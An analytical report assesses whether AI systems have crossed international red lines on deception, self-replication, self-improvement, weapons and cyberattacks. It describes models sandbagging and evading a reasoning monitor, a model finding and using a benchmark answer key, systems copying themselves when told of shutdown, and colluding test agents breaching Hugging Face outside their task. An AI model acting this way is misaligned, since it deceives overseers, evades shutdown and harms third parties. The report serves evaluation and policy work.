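Suppose a model has a probability p of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. After ten failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 26%, so the model could still succeed one time in four. After 100 failures the limit is about 3%, and it takes 299 to bring it below 1%. Even a model that succeeds on average once in 200 tries would give an attacker who tries 200 times a 63% chance of getting in. Drafters therefore need to specify how often a model must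 succeed before it counts as capable.

These limits hold only for the test that was run. More *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out everything a system can do, may produce a success where there had been only failures. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. Results also depend on how testers count refusals. On one test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's real ability is probably somewhere in between, so this test alone can't show which side of the threshold it is on.

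A success also doesn't prove that a model has the capability being tested if the test was faulty. In another OpenAI test, models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from March 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. This demonstrated a different capability from the one the benchmark measures.

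### Five kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from proxy tasks, such as exam questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. Testers can give the same questions to every new model and compare the scores with those of human experts. But a model may do well on the questions and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory. Proxy tasks also become less useful once most models score near the top, because the test can't distinguish a model just over the line from one far beyond it.

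A full simulation is more convincing, because the model has to complete every step of the task in a copy of the real setting. But the copy may lack a guard who would notice an intruder, and the model may realise that the setting isn't real. In simulated cyber exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour. Other language models generated the results of Astra's actions, so the exercises are poor evidence that the attacks would have worked.

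Trials with human subjects measure uplift most directly. Researchers compare how well one group does a task with the model and another does it without. Asking volunteers to make a nerve agent would be unethical, so researchers have to use a harmless substitute. Trials also need many volunteers. If 10% of people could complete the task unaided and 20% with the model (invented figures), researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds no clear effect therefore doesn't show that there is none. Trials may still become essential. Jackson and colleagues expect that it will get harder to find out how well attackers do without AI, because people will be using it in ways nobody notices.

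An incident outside a test removes the doubt about realism. After OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody needed a simulation to establish that it could get out of that sandbox. In the notation used earlier, an incident can put q, the probability that the system has the capability, close to 1 while providing little information about r, the probability that harm follows. The damage also depends on what the intruder was after, how quickly the defenders reacted and how much luck was involved. A year with few reported incidents is weak evidence too. Jackson and colleagues point out that companies tend to publicise successes rather than failures, and that databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part.

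A developer's own statement carries the most weight when it goes against the developer's interests. A company that announces its model has crossed a threshold risks restrictions, although it may also be promoting the model. A statement that a model is below a threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it. For example, OpenAI thinks it unlikely that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, because a monitor always caught the model when it was told to solve hard maths problems in secret. The critical post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls this claim unjustified. OpenAI did test the ability directly, but it still inferred from repeated failures that the model lacked the ability.

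### From a test result to a probability

A regulator has to turn a test result into a probability before comparing it with a ban's cut-off. As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, so each has a 30% chance of having it before testing. Suppose also that the test detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't.

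The test flags 210 of the 300 capable models and 35 of the 700 others. A flagged model therefore has a 210 in 245 chance of being capable, or about 86%. The test passes the remaining 755 models, of which 90 are capable, so a model that passes still has about a 12% chance of being capable.

Now suppose that capable models underperform on purpose, and the test catches only 30% of them. It then passes 875 models, 210 of them capable, so a model that passes still has a 24% chance of being capable.

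The ban in the earlier example applied once the chance that a model was capable reached 10% (q* = 0.1). A model that started with a 30% chance would remain illegal even after an honest pass, because its chance of being capable would still be 12%. The test would have to detect just over 75% of capable models before a pass could bring that chance below 10%. If the ban applied from 20%, an honest pass would make the model legal, but a pass from a model that might be underperforming wouldn't.

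The developer and the regulator will also argue about the starting probability. If the developer persuades the regulator that only one such model in ten is capable, an honest pass leaves about a 3% chance that this one is, and the model is legal under either ban. The regulator could ask for a second test. If its errors were independent of the first test's, two passes would reduce the original 30% to about 4%. But if the model hid its ability both times for the same reason, the second pass adds no evidence. Regulators should therefore prefer a different testing method to repeating the same test.

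### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Li and colleagues scored each model on how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked the models outright. They also drew the real conversations from public collections, which are unlikely to match what any company's users type.

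Other researchers look for signs that a model has noticed a test without being asked about it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the lower setting. Anthropic also reported significantly more of these remarks in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. Counting them misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

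There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's weaker finding that suppressing the model's internal sense of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had little effect on others. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would protect real users too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the research and notes that the effects differ in size and direction between models.

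Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because they use the same test-like conditions. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it stays under a limit of 10% in real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it detects a test, its real rate is 25% and the claim is false. They conclude that test recognition can overturn a claim that a model stays below a threshold, but not a claim that it can do something under test conditions. The threshold problem applies especially to deception, which a model has most reason to suppress when it detects that it is being watched.

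### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

Sceptics reply that experimenters often set up this behaviour themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an influential early study in which researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. In another, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Such experiments are weak evidence that models will sandbag unprompted, but they show that models can sandbag, which is what matters for a red line on capability.

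Current methods for detecting sandbagging are not very good. One comes from clinical psychology, where doctors use multiple-choice tests to identify patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 is very unlikely by chance, so someone who scores 10 probably knew the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model could also avoid detection by scoring 40 when it could have scored 90.

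Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested detection as a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and secretly trained some of them to sandbag, or underperform, unless a password appeared in the prompt. It gave the honest models odd habits to confuse the second team, which had to find the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

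Training worked much better for elicitation than for detection. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a regulator who only needs to know whether a model has a capability can use the higher score without deciding why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being trained to. They also had too few models to estimate a detection rate, so the 70% and 30% in the worked example can't come from their results.

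### The deception line

A system that crossed the Beijing line against consistent deception would also make the evidence about the other four lines less reliable. In the worked example, a pass would leave a 24% chance of a dangerous capability instead of 12%. A regulator who only suspected deception would also have to adjust her estimate. If she thought there was a one in five chance that a capable model would deliberately underperform, she should put the test's detection rate at 62%, and a pass would leave a chance of about 15%.

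The deception line is hard to test because a model that has crossed it may appear not to have. Testers can instead order a model to deceive them and see whether their usual checks catch it. OpenAI did this with Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When it told them to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

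That is strong evidence on part of the line. The line forbids an ability, so it doesn't matter that Astra was following instructions, and missing about nine mistakes in ten looks fairly consistent. However, Astra fooled an automated monitor, not its designers, who could also compare its scores with those of earlier versions or train it on a correct example. This evidence neither shows that Astra crossed the deception line nor rules it out. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having staff estimate each model's ability with every method they have, without telling them which models were instructed to underperform.

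### Three standards of proof

Whether Astra counts as having crossed the deception line therefore depends on the standard of proof. A regulator could require proof that a model has crossed the line, require evidence that it more likely than not has, or treat the line as crossed unless the developer rules it out. The table applies all three standards to the worked example, with "shown" set at 95% or more and "not ruled out" at 10% or more. Both thresholds are arbitrary.

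| Evidence | Chance of capability | Crossing shown? | More likely than not? | Not ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent tests flag the model | 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One test flags it | 86% | No | Yes | Yes |
| It passes, but may be underperforming | 24% | No | No | Yes |
| It passes honestly | 12% | No | No | Yes |
| It passes two independent tests honestly | 4% | No | No | No |

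Requiring proof that a line has been crossed puts the burden on whoever alleges it, usually the regulator. This suits punishment because it protects developers from fines based on one faulty test. It is a poor standard for deciding whether to allow a release that can't be undone, because a developer that tests badly benefits from producing little evidence against itself.

English and American courts use the *more likely than not* standard in most civil cases. The regulator still has to make the case, but once the evidence puts the probability that a line was crossed above 50%, the developer has to rebut it or lose. One flagged test is enough under this standard. Its weakness is that a model with a 40% chance of being able to help make a pathogen would be legal.

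The *not ruled out* standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. IDAIS chose something close to this in its Beijing statement. One advantage is that careless testing hurts the developer. But like an absolute moral constraint, the standard needs a cut-off, and even with one, weak tests can keep a harmless model off the market for a long time.

Developers already use this last standard when they classify a model as a precaution. OpenAI first determined that Astra "might reach" its Critical level in cybersecurity and tightened its controls, and later determined that it does. It treats Astra as High in biology "precautionarily", and accepts that further laboratory studies with people might change that classification. It was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra fell short of the threshold on each of four proxy tests, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat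 the model as Critical. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI itself chose which standard to apply at each level.

A precautionary classification burdens a company fairly little because it leads to stronger safeguards, not a ban. If it led to a ban, the company would have a good reason to avoid making it. A treaty could avoid this problem by attaching different consequences to different standards of proof. For instance, a developer might have to hold back a release until it rules out a crossing, but face fines only if the regulator shows that it crossed the line.

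Whichever standard applies, the developer should produce most of the evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the model's best performance. But it shouldn't judge whether that evidence is good enough, because it has a financial interest in the answer. An independent regulator could do that, but only with much better access than outside testers get now. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow the model through longer tasks. A regulator would also need permission to train the model, since brief training was the only method that reliably restored the sandbagging models' performance in Taylor and colleagues' contest.

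## Has the self-replication and self-improvement line been crossed?

The title of a December 2024 paper by four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the replication line. A year later, the UK's AISI judged that even much stronger models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions. The two teams had tested different abilities. The Beijing line forbids a system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", but doesn't make clear which of these abilities would count as crossing it.

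### Copying files the system already has

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, started it in the folder that held its own files, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end and nobody had stepped in. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten, and neither refused in any trial.

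Ten trials give only a rough idea of the rates. The Llama system's true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. That matters little for a ban on a capability, since one genuine success settles it. It matters more how much help the systems had. They had their files, powerful hardware, an explicit instruction and no opponent. The copy ran on the same machine as the original, so anyone who unplugged the machine would have stopped both. (The team had first made copies across two networked machines, then moved to an isolated one for safety.)

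The systems also made some odd mistakes. In some trials the Llama system didn't account for a copy needing its own model, and once it started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict.

In the paper's most alarming result, a system copied itself before it was shut down because a person had added code that detected the shutdown and ordered it to replicate first. This shows how someone could make a system harder to switch off, which is a real danger, but it doesn't show a system resisting shutdown without being told to.

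Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, made the task harder and tested 32 models. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a kind of sealed-off virtual computer, which the system had to log in to obtain. The team also left some necessary software off the installation list, which the system had to notice and install. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two highest success rates the team highlights were both 70%. A model with only 14 billion parameters (another name for weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30% of trials. The other 21 systems may still be able to replicate, because a system with a success rate as high as 26% could plausibly fail ten times in a row.

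The login was not much of an obstacle, since the instructions included the address and password. In another scenario, though, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. This is the Fudan result closest to copying without approval. However, the researchers built the scenario to see whether a system would copy itself, and a successful run doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

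OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models on similar tasks and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues think those companies didn't draw out their models' full abilities. The Fudan software made each model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked, which may well have helped. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, and the model had to install Mistral-7B, a small public model, rather than a copy of itself. A model like OpenAI's o1 can't easily copy itself as the Fudan systems did, because its weights are on the company's servers. If it copied only the software around it, the copy would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched those servers off.

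### Obtaining weights, money and computers

AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, covers more of what a system would need to replicate without help. Its 20 tasks fall into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping access afterwards. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

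The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the best scores on 11 of these tasks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a model on the new computers and keep access to them.

A model could average 60% across the stages and still have a very low chance of completing the whole sequence. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages and 30% at each of the last two (an invented split) averages 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 53%, though each failure would give defenders a chance to notice. The UK AI Security Institute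 (AISI) points out that a real system would have to avoid detection throughout. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

Fudan's fairly weak models managed the stage at which AISI's strongest models struggled, most likely because Fudan had done much of that stage for them. Its systems started with a complete folder of their own files and received a machine that could run them. AISI also wrote that there was no evidence yet of models replicating spontaneously. That is hard to reconcile with Fudan's shutdown scenario, unless one discounts behaviour in scenarios designed to invite it.

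### Breaking in, and smaller models

In a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, models had to break into the target computer before copying anything to it, which Fudan's test had not required. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news article on the study, reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of trials and a larger one in 19%. After a single prompt, the smaller model spread to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

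Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were installing Qwen, because their own weights aren't available to copy. The results are evidence of hacking skill, and only indirectly of self-replication. If either model obtained its own weights, it could probably install them too, provided it found large enough hardware.

Palisade had planted the weaknesses that the models exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results on a network with even moderate monitoring. He also thought it would be very easy to notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes to each new victim. Another expert, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that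 replication is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos because of the resources it needs.

The objection about size weakens as small models improve. Anthropic tested small models on cheap hardware and published the results on 12 October 2026. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that a model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 32-step copying task, the length of one successful Fudan run, would take about 11 hours if each step needed 500 tokens. Anthropic's researchers worried less about speed than about how to shut down a system with no central point to switch off.

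In the third experiment, eight cloud machines imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, completed the copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. The researchers expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate, though they called this a rough estimate.

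Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that GLM-5.2, the model that directed the operation, did not replicate itself. The imitation devices were too small to run it, so it stayed on a separate server throughout. The devices also had an open connection that required no login. Anthropic's researchers disclosed both limits and said the open connection made their result an upper bound on real-world success. The company stresses in Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* that it has not shown a rogue system spreading through real homes.

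In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the computers it infects, so it doesn't need a server of its own. Clark calls it self-sufficient, but a prototype is still a long way from a virus that survives on defended networks.

### Matching the results to the wording

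| Result | What people supplied | What the system did | Fit with the Beijing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Instruction, files, hardware | Started a copy on the same machine | Copied itself, with approval |
| Fudan, 2025 | Instruction, files, login details | Started a copy in a new container | Copied itself, with approval |
| Fudan, 2025, shutdown scenario | Files, access and the scenario | Copied itself without an instruction | Copied itself, without explicit approval |
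| RepliBench, 2025 | Simplified, separate tasks | Over 60% success on 11 tasks | Parts of the process only |
| Palisade, 2026, Qwen | Instruction, weakened targets | Broke in and copied itself | Copied itself, with approval |
| Palisade, 2026, Claude and GPT | Instruction, weakened targets | Broke in and installed Qwen | Did not copy itself |
| Anthropic, 2026, GLM-5.2 | Open devices, a separate server | Directed copying to eight machines | Left no working copy of itself |

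The line covers what a system is "able to" do, so whether it has been crossed depends on whether anything stops a system from copying itself unasked. In nearly every experiment, the researchers explicitly told the system to replicate, so running these experiments would not have crossed a line that forbade only unapproved copying. A company can guard the weights of a model on its own servers, but the weights of Qwen models are already public. Downloadable models are therefore the best candidates for having crossed the line.

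Whether the Fudan systems crossed the line depends on what "assistance" means. If it means help during the run, they had none and crossed the line in 2024. If it includes supplying the files and the computer, they had a lot of assistance and did not cross the line. The first reading is awkward because, as O'Reilly notes, malware has been copying itself for decades, so a language model would cross the line by doing something that far simpler programs already do. The second reading fits the danger better, since a copy is frightening because people can't find it or switch it off. But on that reading, the line stays uncrossed until a system can buy or steal what it needs.

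Whether the line has been crossed depends on which of the two readings is used. Several teams have shown that models can copy themselves under favorable conditions. No team has shown a system that obtains its own resources and survives people's attempts to remove it. Palisade's results make such a system harder to rule out, though, and IDAIS puts the burden on developers to show that their systems won't cross the line. A developer about to publish a capable model's weights would have trouble showing this, because it can't control the hardware, software or instructions that other people will give the model.

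OpenAI's sandbox breakout in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. A model can act on somebody else's computer while its weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can still stop it by switching those servers off.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

The self-improvement half of the line covers building new systems as well as changing old ones. Most of the evidence comes from the companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September Anthropic published an index on which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI has claimed to have an automated research intern.

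But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. That finding is compatible with the 26%. If the work Claude leads took no time and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, an increase of about 35%. AI would have to do 50% of the work instantly to double the pace, and 80% to reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. The index measures who leads the work, not how long it takes, so this is only a rough guide.

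The same reasoning applies to the figure for code. If writing code took a quarter of the time on a project, automating 80% of it would speed up the project by 25%. Anthropic may also be using the extra code for things it would not otherwise have attempted, which would be useful without making the next model arrive sooner.

Outside tests are more mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews several. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, the top result rose from 17% to 64% between October 2024 and February 2026. On PRBench, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and on NatureBench agents matched the published results on only a minority of tasks. Most of these results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they probably understate what current systems can do. But contest results may also overstate research ability, because a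 contest provides a score to improve, and much of the difficulty in research is deciding what is worth trying.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of the research while people keep the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles by itself. The companies' accounts of 2026 fit the second stage. In June, Jungco (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warning* that AI systems were not yet building their own successors, while Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected AI would soon advance itself "without human involvement".

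Those 25 people are not a representative sample. The team invited 182 people and recruited seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the group's agreement on the stages may partly reflect who chose to take part.

### Does general approval satisfy the line?

A company's managers may approve an AI-led research programme as a whole without approving each change to the model. Whether that crosses the line depends on how much approval and assistance the line requires.

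There is currently a fairly strong case that using Claude to help develop AI models doesn't count as self-improvement. People choose which models to train, pay for the training and supervise the work, and on Anthropic's own index they still led most of it in August. Staff use Claude to help make a different model; it isn't rewriting itself. Programmers have long used a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, to build the compiler's next version. Hardly anyone calls that self-improvement, because people decide what to change.

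The case that the line has been crossed starts from the word "explicit", because approving a research programme may not mean approving every improvement it produces. Approval can also become a formality. A supervisor who signs off 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. One professor told Field and colleagues that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck", and that companies would then try to remove people from the process.

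On the evidence so far, the self-improvement part of the line has not been crossed, because people still do much more than approve the work. But the signatories did not specify how much human assistance is enough, so the line could still count as uncrossed after AI had taken over nearly all the work.

Field and colleagues leave out the requirement for human assistance when they quote the Beijing line. Under their version, as under the Global Call's example, a director could authorise a fully automated research programme without crossing the line.

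Outsiders may not see when a company has automated that much. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. A regulator would therefore need the company's internal records, including who approved each training run, what they read before deciding and how often they said no. If staff had approved every proposal within seconds for six months, that would be better evidence of a breach than the share of code that AI wrote.

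## Have the weapons and cyberattack lines been crossed?

The best public evidence on weapons is a carefully controlled laboratory trial that used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, but the trial produced few successes. The evidence on cyberattacks includes unplanned break-ins at real organisations, which happened under conditions that nobody can repeat.

### A trial with 153 novices

The Beijing line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI does anything like this. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone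 for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

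The trial showed so little because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to tell those apart. A trial would need about 355 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 6% to 8.4% would take about 1,800 in each. Researchers could get more successes by choosing an easier task, but that task would be less like making a weapon.

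The group with language models showed some signs of a benefit. It did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, and it learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust.

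Whether 1.4 is "substantial" depends on a threshold that the IDAIS signatories never gave. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the models at least doubled success. If "substantially" means a doubling, then by the standards of proof in the earlier example, a crossing is neither shown nor more likely than not, but it isn't ruled out, because 13% is above the 10% cut-off. If it means a tripling, the chance falls to about 1%, and a crossing is ruled out.

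The trial also fits the line's wording rather loosely. The line covers any "actors", and a trained biologist may get much more from a language model than a novice who can't spot its mistakes. The line concerns designing weapons, whereas the participants were given the genetic sequences and had to do the bench work. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial did not cover chemical or nuclear weapons.

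The trial's models are also out of date. They often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial is also a reason not to infer too much from newer models' test scores. The 2025 models already beat experts on written biology tests, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

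### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic and OpenAI acted without waiting for a trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

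Claude Opus 4 was among the models that the novices used a month later, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision. The results don't show that the decision was wrong, because they would not have brought a company that must prove its model safe any closer to doing so. But the decision was precautionary, so it isn't evidence that the model crossed the line.

In 2026 Anthropic distinguished between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. This distinction matters for the Beijing line, which uses the word "design". A known weapon already has a design, so a model that helps a novice make one mostly increases her ability to produce it. Read literally, the line is therefore closer to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The novice trial is evidence about known weapons, since the researchers specified the participants' target.

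A literal reading would leave out much of what people fear, which is that a model will let many more people make weapons that only a few laboratories can make now. The second half of the IDAIS line, on violating the weapons conventions, may have been meant to cover this. Writing "design or produce" would remove the doubt.

Nobody has publicly shown that a model has crossed the weapons line. Developers haven't shown that their models haven't crossed it either, which IDAIS says is their responsibility.

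### A simulated attack in 32 steps

For cyberattacks, AISI built a simulated network that a model can take over only by completing 32 steps. In April 2026 a model got through all of them for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The best result later rose to six of ten.

With so few attempts, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65% in the first case and from 26% to 88% in the second, so these figures alone don't prove that models improved. They do show that a model can complete a long attack. If the steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would require about 96% success at each step, and six times in ten about 98%.

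As with any simulation, however, the result leaves open whether the attack would succeed against a defended company or do serious damage there.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to see what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

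Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets related to the test.

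OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software, then found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They also copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's computers. They went from one worker to control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

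Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, when its staff found stolen login details matching those Hugging Face had already replaced. The two companies therefore reached the same conclusion from different evidence, and neither account depends wholly on the other.

Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had got them.

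Accounts of what the agents understood also differed. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents may not have seen their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR reported that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and had joined because they thought it would help the group. METR's evidence is better because it comes from the transcripts. Neither disagreement affects whether a ban on an ability has been broken.

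METR's report also has weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

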